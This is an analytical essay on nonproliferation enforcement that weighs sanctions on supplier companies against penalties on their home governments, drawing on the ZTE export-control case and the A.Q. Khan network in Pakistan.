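# Sanctioning Companies or Penalizing Their Home States in Nonproliferation Enforcement

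## The choice between company and government, and the tools for each

Nonproliferation enforcement is how governments respond when someone supplies a nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programme in breach of treaties, UN resolutions or export laws. The supplier is often a private firm, which may be based in a country on good terms with the government that wants to stop the trade. That government can impose a company sanction, meaning any penalty aimed at a named firm or person. It can also impose a state penalty, meaning any penalty on a government or its whole economy, such as the loss of aid, credit or export privileges, either instead of the company sanction or alongside it.

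In a hypothetical case, a small trading firm sells guidance units to another country's army, which wants them for missiles that will carry nuclear warheads. The firm describes the units on the customs form as civilian aircraft parts, and the cargo leaves port without inspection. A third state learns of the shipment and protests. The government of the firm's home state (the state where a firm is registered or operates, and whose government could stop it) replies that it knew nothing. The third state must then decide whether to punish the firm, which made the sale, or the government, which could have prevented it and could prevent the next one.

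Such cases come up regularly. On September 29, 2026, the US Treasury and State Departments sanctioned 13 individuals and entities, some of them in Russia, China, Hong Kong and Pakistan, for helping Iran obtain weapons and components (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement*).

### What a government answers for

International law limits when a state is responsible for what its companies do. Under the articles on state responsibility adopted by the International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that codifies such rules, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. A private firm's conduct is not, as such, attributable to the state. The commission explained in its commentary that this confines responsibility to what the state does as an organization and respects the autonomy of people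 who act on their own account. The main exception is a firm that acts on a government's instructions or under its direction or control. That control must extend to the particular operation, so subsidies and general dependence on the state are not enough.

The home government in the invented case is therefore responsible for the sale itself only if it ordered or ran the sale. It may still be responsible for its own failures. After several members of a border commission were murdered on Greek soil in 1923, jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminals to justice.

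UN Security Council *Resolution 1540* (2004) imposes a comparable duty for weapons technology. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all member states. Every state must control the export, transit and transshipment of weapons of mass destruction, their means of delivery and related materials. It must also check end users, control the financing and transport of such exports, and penalize violators. Chatham House, a London research institute, pointed out that the duty covers sales to foreign armies as well as dealings with private parties. However, the resolution covers missiles and drones only if they are specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and it requires "appropriate effective" controls without defining them. The Council also accepted that some states lack the laws, experience or money to comply, and invited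 others to help them.

Ignorance is therefore a better defence for some governments than for others. A home state that licenses exports, inspects cargo and prosecutes the trader once it learns of the sale has probably done its duty, even though the guidance units arrived. One with no licensing office, or with an office that never refuses an application, has breached the resolution by omission. Outsiders often struggle to tell the two apart because the evidence is in the home government's files.

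Resolution 1540 contains no penalty for a state that fails to comply. The Security Council created a committee to receive reports and reserved the right to take further decisions. Punishment is mostly left to individual governments, and many of the measures they can take do not require a finding of a breach. A government may ordinarily stop giving aid, or refuse to license its own exports, for policy reasons alone.

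### Tools that name a firm

The US Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, dates the list to 1997, when its purpose was to slow the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State jointly decide whom to list. Listing restricts a firm's supply of American goods, but the firm can still sell to Americans and use American banks. The harm to the firm depends on how much it needs those goods, and the American exporter also loses a customer. The trader in the invented case would be barely affected if it bought its guidance units from a local workshop.

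Commerce has widened the list's reach to deal with this. According to Chen's *Making Sense of Sanctions* (2022), the first attempt to cut off the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei failed, in part because many of its inputs came from factories outside the United States. Officials then extended the restriction to foreign goods made with American equipment. Subsidiaries remain a gap because Commerce has to list each one separately. It issued a rule in September 2025 to cover the affiliates of listed firms but suspended it two months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

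Blocking sanctions are harsher. Treasury freezes a party's assets and bars Americans from dealing with it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Global Network Procuring Weapons for Iranian Regime*, a 2026 press release, lists a typical set of targets: an aviation company in Tehran, a supplier in Nigeria, an Italian national in Milan, an air transport firm in Moscow and three individuals who worked with them. Americans who hold these parties' property must freeze and report it. The ban also covers transactions that only pass through the United States, and it extends automatically to any entity of which blocked parties together own at least half. Treasury can fine violators under strict liability, without proving that they knew they were breaking the rules.

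A blocking designation gets most of its force from the dollar. Because banks route most foreign trade payments through New York, CNAS likened designation to ejection from the "basic financial plumbing of the global economy." It mainly hurts the firm, its staff and its lawful customers, but it also burdens American companies, which have to screen their partners and audit their supply chains. The home government is seldom the intended target. CNAS counted 258 blocking designations of Chinese persons between 2000 and 2022 under programmes not directed at China, many of them for aid to Iran or other proliferation, and 67 under programmes that were.

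A third American instrument, the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act (INKSNA), is designed specifically for suppliers and sanctions foreigners who trade in weapons-related goods with those three countries. The U.S. Department of State's *Imposition of Nonproliferation Measures Against Foreign Persons* (2026) applied it on January 22, 2026 to six parties, including companies in China, the United Arab Emirates, Lebanon and South Korea. For two years, US agencies may not buy from them or give them assistance, the government may not sell them arms, and they may not receive controlled American goods that need an individual licence. INKSNA does not freeze assets, so a firm that never sold to the US government and needs no controlled American goods loses little beyond its reputation.

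One attraction of the law, as the South Korean listing shows, is that Washington can punish an ally's company without penalizing the ally. When the State Department sanctioned 30 parties in 10 countries in March 2017, it stated that the measures did not apply to the parties' countries or governments, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. imposes sanctions on 30 INKSNA violators*.

Secondary sanctions are penalties threatened against foreigners, often banks, who deal with a sanctioned party. A foreign bank that wants to make dollar payments normally keeps a correspondent account at an American bank. If it knowingly handles a significant transaction for certain blocked parties, the U.S. Department of the Treasury can restrict or close that account. The bank may have had nothing to do with the weapons trade, but it stands to lose far more than it earns in fees from one trading company. The threat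 is meant to make the bank drop the customer, whatever its own government's position.

Each of these measures is imposed by a single country. When the UN Security Council or one of its committees designates a firm or person, every state must act against that party, including its home state. This needs wide agreement, since any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The Council also has no banks, ports or police of its own, so national regulators have to freeze the accounts and national customs officers have to hold the cargo. A designation that names only a firm is therefore, in practice, an instruction to governments, and the government with the most to do may be the one that let the firm trade in the first place. Some designated firms have continued to operate under other names.

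The United States uses its own sanctions authority as well as UN resolutions. In a 2026 statement on Iranian procurement, which appears in Iran Watch's *Targeting Facilitators of IRGC Weapons Procurement*, the State Department cited renewed Security Council resolutions that forbid member states to supply the items involved to Iran. But the Treasury designations that accompanied the statement were made under a US executive order.

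Criminal charges, unlike the measures above, require a court to convict. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (2010) lists the maximum penalty at that time for a willful violation of the main US arms export law as a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. The penalty falls on the individual or company convicted. But prosecutors need evidence they can show in court, an offence under their own country's law, and usually custody of the defendant. The home state can also bring charges, and Resolution 1540 requires it at least to have and enforce criminal or civil penalties.

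### Tools that reach a government

Cutting aid is the oldest state penalty in this field. A US law of 1976 ended economic and military aid to countries that deliver or receive equipment for enriching uranium without international safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service, a related section also stops arms sales and most government credit to any state that transfers a nuclear explosive device to a country without nuclear weapons. Congress writes the rule and the President decides whether the facts meet it. The threat of losing aid cannot deter a government that receives none. Cutting aid can also hurt people who had no part in the export, so these laws usually exempt food and humanitarian relief. Broad sanctions of all kinds fell out of favour in the mid-to-late 1990s after reports of the toll on civilians.

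A credit freeze withholds loans, guarantees and export finance. Washington can order its own Export-Import Bank to stop lending, but this also hurts American exporters whose customers needed the loans. In the international development banks it has only a vote, and no single country can block a loan. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2016) reports that in May 2016 the banks considered eight requests involving China, worth about $209 million, and the United States abstained on six because of human rights and other concerns.

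Satellite-launch limits are suited to penalizing a state that sells launches on its rockets. The US government refuses export licences for American satellites, or satellites with American parts, that would be launched on those rockets. President George H. W. Bush first did this to China in 1989 in response to the killings around Tiananmen Square, rather than to proliferation. He and President Clinton waived the restriction case by case until the State Department stopped processing the licences in February 2000. The limits take customers from the launching state's rocket industry, but they also leave American satellite makers with one fewer supplier of launches.

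Finally, a government can tighten licensing for a whole country. The Commerce Department sorts trading partners into groups, and exporters to the less trusted groups need licences for more goods and are refused more often. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a new example. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed licences to send advanced computing chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying customers with American headquarters. Commerce cited the risk of diversion, in which controlled goods reach a user or use that the exporter's government did not permit. It sees these countries as possible transit states, home states through which goods or computing power pass to a buyer elsewhere. The rule also makes honest importers there wait for licences. US officials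 do not usually call export controls sanctions, because the controls' stated purpose is to meet legal obligations, but the Congressional Research Service observed that the effect can be the same.

### Both targets in one law

The U.S. Congress' *Iran-Iraq Arms Non-Proliferation Act of 1992* included penalties for both companies and governments. Senator John McCain, who sponsored it with then-Senator Al Gore, later said in *The Iran-Iraq Arms Nonproliferation Amendments Act* that its purpose was to sanction third parties that helped Iran and Iraq rebuild their weapons capabilities.

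Section 1604 covers persons, a term that includes companies and their successors, parents and subsidiaries. A person who knowingly and materially helps Iran or Iraq acquire destabilizing advanced conventional weapons loses US government contracts and export licences for two years. Section 1605 applies the same test to foreign governments, but its penalties are more numerous and last one year. The United States suspends aid, votes against development-bank loans, halts joint weapons production and military technical exchanges, and stops arms exports. The President may also use emergency powers to impose almost any other economic restriction.

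Suppose the buyer in the invented case were Iran and the President judged the missiles to be among the weapons that the Act covers. The firm, if it knew what it was selling, would fall under section 1604. Its government would fall under section 1605 only if the government itself had made the transfer. One that looked away, or never set up a licensing office, would escape. Congress thus followed the ordinary rule of attribution and attached no penalty to a failure of control, which the Security Council made a breach of duty only in 2004. (State-owned industry blurs the line, and US missile law can treat some government activity as that of a "person".)

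The Act also left room for diplomacy. Its definition of aid excluded the new assistance programme for Russia and other former Soviet states, and the President could waive any of the mandatory penalties if doing so was essential to the national interest and Congress had 15 days' notice. Other statutes give the home government a chance to deal with the firm itself. Under the missile sanctions law, the President can spare a firm if its government belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states, and has dealt with the violation through its own courts or enforcement agencies. Under the chemical and biological weapons law, the President can delay sanctions for up to 180 days while pressing the firm's government to end the trade.

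### Three ways to judge a measure

Officials who impose these penalties can have different aims. One is to change the target's behavior, so that a firm stops selling or a government prosecutes the trader and starts to enforce its export laws. The U.S. Department of the Treasury describes this as the ultimate goal of its sanctions and links it to the prospect of removal from the list. INKSNA is poorly suited to this goal because its measures normally lapse after two years whether or not the supplier has reformed.

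The measure also hinders a target that does not intend to change. The trader carries on, but it has to find a new bank, set up a front company (a firm that hides who it buys, sells or ships for), pay more, or deliver late. In its press release on the Iranian network, Treasury mentions disruption as well as changed behaviour. Jason Bartlett, a sanctions researcher at CNAS, told Chen that officials do not always expect sanctions to change behaviour.

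The third result is deterrence. Other traders see what happened to this one and turn down the next order, or other governments tighten their controls before anyone penalizes them.

A measure can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so a defender who picks the standard afterward can call almost any measure a success. Evaluators also have to check the firm and its government separately. A blocking order may ruin a trading firm while its home government does nothing, leaving a competitor to take over the contract. An aid cut may produce a strict new export law while the trader moves its office across the border. Changes of course are the best documented, through court cases, statutes and repeat sanctions on firms that made new transfers after an earlier penalty. Hindrance is harder to measure because it shows up in prices and delays that buyers keep secret. Deterrence is the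 hardest to establish because it consists of sales that did not happen.

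## The case for sanctioning the company

In the 1990s the UN Security Council put Iraq under a comprehensive embargo, and the harm to Iraqi civilians turned many diplomats against sanctions on whole countries. *Enhancing Legitimacy UN Security Council Sanctions by Strengthening Fair and Clear Procedures*, a Swiss briefing paper from 2025, traces the practice of sanctioning individuals to that experience. UN Secretary-General Annan (2000) called sanctions a "blunt instrument" in *Secretary-General Reviews Lessons Learned During ‘Sanctions Decade’*. Under an authoritarian government, he said, ordinary people usually suffer, while the rulers shift the burden onto others, control the scarce goods and profit from the black market. Annan credited the Iraq embargo with considerable success in disarmament, but he objected to how much harm it did and to the fact that civilians bore it.

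Three European governments worked on an alternative. Switzerland brought officials, bankers and academics together in 1998 and 1999 to study how to freeze the money of particular people. Germany held similar meetings on arms embargoes and travel bans, and Sweden then took up enforcement. The UN Security Council's *General issues relating to sanctions* (2001) records their reasoning at a meeting that October. Jenö Staehelin of Switzerland said that targeted sanctions should fall on those responsible for a condemned policy and ideally leave the population and international trade alone. Dieter Kastrup of Germany thought that only targeted sanctions could achieve their goals. But Staehelin said that financial measures alone would not be enough to make a government change course, and Kastrup warned that even the most precise resolution can fail if some states lack the will to carry it out.

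These diplomats mostly had rulers in mind. The Stockholm Process' *Final Report* describes the targets as political leaders, their key supporters and the resources that keep them in power. A company selling missile parts from a third country hardly fits that description. President George W. Bush extended targeted sanctions to such companies in June 2005 with Executive Order 13382, which lets the Treasury and State Departments freeze the assets of weapons proliferators and of the firms and banks that supply and finance them.

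### The Treasury's reasoning

Stuart Levey, the Treasury under secretary who oversaw these measures, defended them before the Senate Banking Committee two years later. Levey (2007), in *Testimony of Stuart Levey*, began from responsibility: a designation singles out a party for what it has done. Treasury had just designated Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank that had handled dozens of multimillion-dollar transactions for Iran's missile industry since at least 2000. An embargo makes no distinction between such a bank and a carpet exporter. (The United States kept its general embargo on Iran all the same, and Levey presented the named targets as an addition to it.)

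A designation also needs no consent from the home state, so Treasury can act quickly even if the firm's own government refuses to prosecute, although gathering the evidence can take years. Bush's order was in force eighteen months before the Security Council adopted its own list of Iranian nuclear and missile parties. In March 2007, only five of the Iranian parties that Washington had named under the order were also on the UN list.

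Levey argued that other governments accept a measure against a named wrongdoer more readily than one against an entire country. In testimony to Congress the following year, the US Department of the Treasury (2008) added that even a government on poor terms with Washington finds it hard to defend a party whose conduct demonstrably threatens global security. On this view, a home state that would fight an embargo on its exports may accept sanctions on one trading company, and the two governments can continue their other dealings.

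Finally, Treasury expected private companies to do much of the enforcement. Its 2008 testimony described targeted measures as a way to "unleash market forces". Banks around the world screen their customers against the American list. Even a bank with no legal duty to drop a listed firm often does so to protect its reputation and its American business. Once a few banks have dropped the firm, those that keep it look worse, so more of them drop it. Their governments can then impose similar measures at little cost, because their own banks have already given up the business.

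Levey attributed this partly to conscience and partly to prudence. Fear of American penalties also plays a part, well beyond banking. Bosch, the German technology company, agreed in 2026 to pay $36 million to settle allegations that it had improperly exported products to Huawei, a listed Chinese company, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. After a few such cases, Washington does not have to instruct every supplier individually.

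### ZTE: from the Iranian contracts to the guilty plea

The best evidence for this reasoning comes from ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, although it sold network equipment rather than weapons. The goods included routers, microprocessors and servers that the United States controls for reasons such as national security and counterterrorism.

In December 2010 ZTE completed contracts to build telephone networks in Iran, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The networks needed American components, which ZTE could not legally send to Iran without a licence. The US Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million* describes how the company took control of a little-known firm, Beijing 8 Star, to pose as the buyer of the American parts. ZTE ended up shipping the parts itself, packing them among its own products and leaving them off the customs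 declarations. About $32 million of American goods reached Iran over six years. ZTE also made 283 shipments of controlled items to North Korea.

Reuters reported on ZTE's business in Iran in March 2012, and US investigators opened a case. ZTE stopped sending new American equipment there, then decided in November 2013 to resume through another intermediary. ZTE deceived its outside lawyers, who then assured investigators that the trade was over. Early in 2016 a team of about 13 employees removed the evidence from company databases, and an automatic function deleted the team's emails every night.

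On March 7, 2016, the Commerce Department put ZTE on the Entity List. The US Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017) cites two of ZTE's own documents as the main basis, one of them a plan for using shell companies to get controlled goods to Iran. Commerce relaxed the restriction after only about three weeks, but the loss of American supplies prompted ZTE to come forward and negotiate, according to Benton's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty*. In April its lawyers began to correct the false statements, after four years of investigation had produced neither step.

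A year later ZTE agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and making a false statement. It had to pay $892 million of a combined $1.19 billion penalty, and Commerce suspended the remaining $300 million for seven years. Commerce also suspended a denial order, which would have banned anyone from supplying ZTE with any goods subject to US export rules, on condition that ZTE told the truth and committed no further violations. The plea agreement added three years of probation under an independent monitor.

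### The 2018 denial order

ZTE broke these terms over staff discipline. In two letters, it had told US officials that it had punished, or would punish, 39 employees and officials for their part in the scheme. When Commerce asked for details in February 2018, ZTE admitted that it had never sent the promised reprimands and that all but one of the people concerned had received their 2016 bonuses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* quotes ZTE's plea for leniency, in which the company argued that it would have been irrational to risk a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to protect some bonuses. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, rejected this argument. It reasoned that if paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, another $300 million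 was unlikely to do so. On April 15 it activated the full seven-year ban. *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban* (Chan, 2018) reported that ZTE announced on May 9 that its "major operating activities" had ceased.

The order had this effect because ZTE relied on American parts. Perez, in *Chips and software explain ZTE's settlement of US sanction charges*, put its American purchases at about $2.6 billion a year, or up to 30 percent of its spending on materials. Qualcomm supplied chips for its phones, and Xilinx and Altera supplied chips for its mobile base stations. American companies also made most of the optical components that ZTE used in fibre networks. Some of these, including tunable lasers and the switches that route different wavelengths of light, had no source outside the United States, according to an analyst cited in Lightwave's *What's next for ZTE, and optical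 suppliers, after ban?* (2018).

ZTE could not escape the ban by redesigning its products to avoid a few sensitive parts, because the ban also covered ordinary off-the-shelf components and commercial software. The research firm Cignal AI pointed out that even a Chinese chipmaker could not lawfully supply ZTE if it had designed the chips with American software. Japanese companies might have filled part of the gap, but Cignal AI's contacts there all said they would not sell to ZTE while they waited for guidance from their own trade ministry. Treasury had described the same behaviour among banks. The order also hurt American suppliers. Acacia Communications, which earned 30 percent of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, lost more than a third of its market value in a day.

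### The appeal from Xi Jinping

In April Cignal AI doubted that anyone, including the Chinese government, would spend much political capital on ZTE. Within weeks Chinese officials had objected to the punishment in talks with a visiting US delegation. On May 13 President Trump tweeted that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, and that he had told the Commerce Department to arrange it. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote (Euronews, 2018). Trump later said Xi had asked him to look into the matter (The Hill, *Trump says ZTE support followed request from Chinese president*).

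This episode fits poorly with the Treasury's reasoning. Washington did not need China's consent to impose the ban, but a request from China's leader helped to end it. The Chinese government defended ZTE even though the company had admitted making false statements. The penalty also affected more than the wrongdoers, since ZTE had over 70,000 employees, most of whom presumably knew nothing about its dealings with Iran. The presidents of both countries took up the company's case during a trade dispute.

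Defenders of company sanctions can reply that ZTE paid heavily for its reprieve. Under the terms described in the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), ZTE paid another $1 billion, placed $400 million in escrow, and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. It also had to retain, for ten years, a team of compliance coordinators selected by Commerce to monitor its exports in real time. The terms also included a new ten-year suspended ban. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross told CNBC, "We still retain the power to shut them down again" (Fortune, 2018). When Commerce lifted the original ban on July 13, members of Congress from both parties still wanted to reinstate it.

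Including the 2017 settlement, ZTE had by then paid almost $1.9 billion. The new oversight was probably the more important change. Five days after the ban, ZTE (2018) had described a compliance committee under its chief executive and a global team of experts. It had given similar assurances since 2016, and Commerce had caught it lying in the meantime. The new coordinators answered to Commerce, so the department no longer had to rely on the company's own assurances.

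The reply is therefore sound for the firm's management and compliance system. It is weaker for the firm's later exports, since some companies return to forbidden trade after a penalty, and it does not apply to the home government, which had sought relief for ZTE. American distrust has also outlasted the settlement. *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (Deng, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the US communications regulator was extending an import ban to older ZTE equipment.

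### When the argument holds

Fines did little to make ZTE honest. The company negotiated after losing American supplies in 2016, lied again after agreeing to pay $892 million, and replaced its leadership after losing the supplies a second time. The cutoffs put pressure on ZTE because it depended on American goods. A firm that needs dollars or American customers might be just as vulnerable, but one that buys its parts locally and is paid in another currency would not be.

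Huawei was less exposed than ZTE because it had its own chip designer, HiSilicon, and had invested heavily in optical research before 2016. Commerce listed Huawei in 2019 and had to widen the controls the following year. Huawei also fought the criminal charges, which ZTE had not done. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026) announced on November 24 that, after a three-month trial, a jury had found Huawei guilty of offences including violations of US sanctions on Iran. Huawei may have had other reasons to contest the case, but unlike ZTE, it could survive a long fight.

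A firm that knows it is at risk can also reduce its dependence, so a government that threatens a cutoff and then waits gives the firm time to stockpile parts or find other suppliers. According to Cignal AI, the brief 2016 ban led to stockpiling of components in China. ZTE and Huawei stopped stockpiling when the danger seemed to have passed, so ZTE had little in reserve when the 2018 order came.

The target also needs a way out of sanctions. Kieran Prendergast, a senior UN official, urged the Council to specify the steps that would end each set of sanctions, according to the UN Security Council's *General issues relating to sanctions* (2000). CSIS's *The New Arms Race* (2022) argued that a target has little incentive to comply without an exit. ZTE had one, and it was worth the price. The same commentary noted that China had since passed laws that let it punish companies for obeying foreign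 sanctions, so a supplier in ZTE's position today might face penalties from both sides.

Customers may find it easy to replace even a firm that depends heavily on the sanctioning state. Levey conceded in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that as Western governments sanctioned Iranian banks, other banks had "stepped into the shoes" of the sanctioned ones. He added that Treasury exposed the substitutes in turn, which made private companies more wary of Iran. Such pressure raises the buyer's costs, but the buyer can still get what it needs. Ruining a firm cuts off a weapons programme's supply only if few others can make the product, as with a specialized machine tool or a rare alloy. Many others could replace a trader who only forwards ordinary electronics.

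## The case for penalizing the government

A new firm that takes over a sanctioned trader's business usually operates under the same government and export laws. Several members of the US Congress have therefore wanted to penalize that government, and some nonproliferation analysts also see its tolerance as the root cause of the trade.

Advocates of penalizing the government argue that a foreign state can close its own banks and markets to a firm, but only the home state can refuse the export licence, search the cargo, arrest the owner at home and shut the company down. Sihai Cheng, a Chinese businessman, supplied a firm in Iran's uranium enrichment programme for years. He went to prison only because police arrested him in London in 2014 and Britain extradited him to the United States. According to Lincy (2021), in *Hearing on “China’s Nuclear Forces”*, China took no action against him.

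Punishing a firm also leaves in place the conditions that let it trade. Lincy, who directs the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, testified that China's government tolerates private sales to weapons programmes "if not openly encouraged" them. Many of the sellers have no American business to lose. The State Department sanctioned one of them, the missile-parts dealer Karl Lee, twelve times between 2010 and 2019, and Lincy saw no sign that Beijing had pressed him to stop. (Her own proposals were mostly for more measures against firms, so an analyst can blame the home state without wanting to penalize it.)

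A sale can bring the home state jobs, taxes and the buyer's goodwill, while an investigation may embarrass its own officials. If other governments punish only the firm, the home government gains little by looking into the trade. Penalizing the state is supposed to leave its government worse off if it fails to investigate. At the House Committee on International Relations' hearing *The A.Q. Khan Network* (2006), Representative Brad Sherman applied this reasoning to Pakistan, warning that Congress would provide no benefits unless Pakistan controlled its nuclear technology.

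### The duty of care

The legal argument rests on a state's duty of care, its obligation to take reasonable measures against the harm that people on its territory do to others. The League of Nations' jurists applied such a standard to the murders in Greece, and Resolution 1540 applies a similar one to weapons technology. On this view, a penalty on the state punishes the government for its own failure to act, not for the firm's sale.

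It is less clear whether the duty permits sanctions. The resolution prescribes no penalty, but the Congressional Research Service's 2005 report *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* suggested that the resolution could provide a legal basis for sanctions once other means had failed. A law based on the duty of care would require proof only that officials had failed to act, which is less than the Iran-Iraq Act of 1992 requires.

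### Pakistan and the Khan network

Advocates of state penalties most often cite Abdul Qadeer Khan. In the 1970s Khan, a metallurgist, took stolen designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the Netherlands to Pakistan. There he ran the state laboratory that later bore his name. From the 1980s until about 2002 he and his colleagues sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Their network used a front company in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. It also gave Libya a design for a nuclear weapon, and reportedly earned $100 million from its Libyan deals alone.

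Pakistani officials had reasons to investigate Khan. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that scientists at the laboratory warned the government about him before Pakistan's nuclear tests of May 1998, and that American officials raised suspicions in 2000. In March 2001 Pervez Musharraf, the general who had seized power in 1999, forced Khan to retire from the laboratory but made him a cabinet-level adviser and let him keep travelling. Musharraf later admitted that he had long suspected Khan, and complained that American officials had produced no convincing evidence until the autumn of 2003.

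The United States penalized Khan Research Laboratories on March 24, 2003, for receiving missile technology from a North Korean company. Reeker (2003), speaking for the State Department in *U.S. Imposes Penalties on N. Korean, Pakistani Entities*, said the penalty did not concern nuclear activities. Twelve days before the penalty, the administration had told Congress that the facts about possible nuclear transfers to North Korea did not justify sanctions. Dawn's *Pakistan imported Korean missiles* (2003) reported that the laboratory lost American contracts, licences and the right to export to the United States, though a nuclear weapons laboratory probably had little lawful business of that kind.

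The network collapsed that October, when Italian authorities seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya and American officials showed Musharraf detailed evidence. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said the government had never authorized his sales. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and let him keep his money. Pakistan held Khan under house arrest but did not allow American officials or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to question him in person. Washington had to submit questions through Pakistani officials, who passed back the answers. By May 2006 Pakistan had released the last of about a dozen detainees and prosecuted none.

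The disclosures did little harm to the Pakistani government. Secretary of State Colin Powell called the investigation an internal matter. In June 2004 President Bush named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, which gave it quicker access to surplus American arms. The administration continued to seek money for a five-year, $3 billion aid package and announced in March 2005 that Pakistan could buy F-16 fighter aircraft.

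Some members of Congress tried to penalize Pakistan. Representative Gary Ackerman introduced the *Pakistan Proliferation Accountability Act of 2005*, which would have stopped most military aid and arms sales until American officials could interview Khan freely and Pakistan had met the IAEA's requests for help. Pakistan could have met those conditions, but the bill also required Washington to establish the network's full extent and any links to al-Qaeda, so Pakistan might have cooperated fully without getting the aid and sales resumed. The bill did not become law, and Ackerman's committee voted down a similar amendment. Representative Tom Lantos proposed sanctions unless Pakistan disclosed what it knew, while Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, defended Pakistan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pakistan Introduces Export Control Bill*.

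On January 12, 2009, almost five years after Khan's confession, the State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) announced sanctions on Khan, 12 other people and three companies. The department already believed that Khan's network had stopped operating, so the sanctions cannot be credited with ending it. Seizures, arrests and Libya's decision to give up its weapons programme all came before the sanctions.

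The State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), a cable to American embassies, instructed diplomats to stress that the United States had sanctioned no governments, because the laws in use did not target countries. If reporters asked whether Pakistan had known about the sales, diplomats were to say that Pakistan denied it and that Washington had no information to refute the denial. Yet Pakistan had kept American investigators away from Khan, the man most likely to have that information. In February a Pakistani court released him from house arrest. The Arms Control Association reported that the State Department called the lifting of restrictions on him "regrettable" and still considered him a serious proliferation risk.

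The case supports the claim about incentives, but Pakistan was under a state penalty during much of the period when Khan was selling. A 1985 law, the Pressler Amendment, made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify this, and the United States suspended most economic and all military aid. Khan supplied Libya and North Korea during the following decade.

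Defenders of state penalties can answer that the aid cutoff punished Pakistan for having a bomb, so stopping Khan's exports would not have restored the aid. The remaining sanctions may also have influenced Musharraf. The Congressional Research Service cites a *Los Angeles Times* account that he moved against Khan in 2001 mainly because he wanted Washington to lift them. If the account is right, a state penalty helped remove Khan from his laboratory, though it did not make Pakistan investigate him properly.

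### Afghanistan and the price of a penalty

The Bush administration was lenient because, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Afghanistan. It also feared the consequences if Musharraf fell and Islamists gained control of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. At the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart* (2007), then-Congressman Mike Pence urged colleagues to "tread carefully with this crucial ally."

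Pakistan could also have retaliated. The Congressional Research Service warned that Musharraf might cooperate less against terrorism until Washington released the F-16s. During a visit to Washington in December 2004, he discussed the aircraft with Bush and also hinted that he was losing enthusiasm for the hunt for al-Qaeda along the Afghan border.

A penalty might also have deprived Washington of information about the network. In March 2005, the month of the F-16 announcement, Pakistan agreed to let the IAEA examine nuclear parts that could help its investigation of Iran. The public record does not show whether the two decisions were connected. By 2009 the State Department was crediting Pakistan with helping to shut down the network and maintained that it did not need to question Khan directly.

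Critics thought Washington was getting too little in return. David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, testified in 2006 that Pakistan's information appeared incomplete and that the absence of prosecutions made it look as if the government had something to hide. Ackerman complained at the same hearing that the price of Pakistan's cooperation "keeps going up". He saw no use against al-Qaeda for the submarine-surveillance planes, anti-tank missiles and anti-aircraft guns Washington had supplied.

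Ackerman's complaint suggests a middle course. Washington could have continued the aid that served the war in Afghanistan while withholding the F-16s, which could also carry Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service judged this the least risky form of pressure, and the most likely to succeed if the two governments bargained in secret. It might still have failed. In January 2009, Albright himself advised the incoming Obama administration to rely less on sanctions and more on cooperation with countries and companies, according to Capital FM (2009).

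Washington made a similar choice over Yemen, which had bought 15 Scud missiles from North Korea. In July 2003 it sanctioned the North Korean seller but did not penalize the Yemeni government, citing its relationship with Yemen and Yemen's help against terrorism (AFP's *US slaps sanctions on North Korea over Yemen missile sale* (2003)).

### Bystanders and lost influence

Penalizing a state can hurt people who had nothing to do with the sale, including people in the country that imposes the penalty. After Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, American farm interests feared losing a market, and by July Congress had restored credits for Pakistani purchases of American wheat.

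The usual reply is to choose a narrower penalty. Ackerman's bill would have withheld weapons from the Pakistani armed forces but left economic aid in place. The military was a reasonable target because its personnel guarded the nuclear facilities, and Khan could hardly have moved equipment without help from some of them. Such a penalty would still have punished the whole military for the conduct of a few officers, but it would have spared most civilians.

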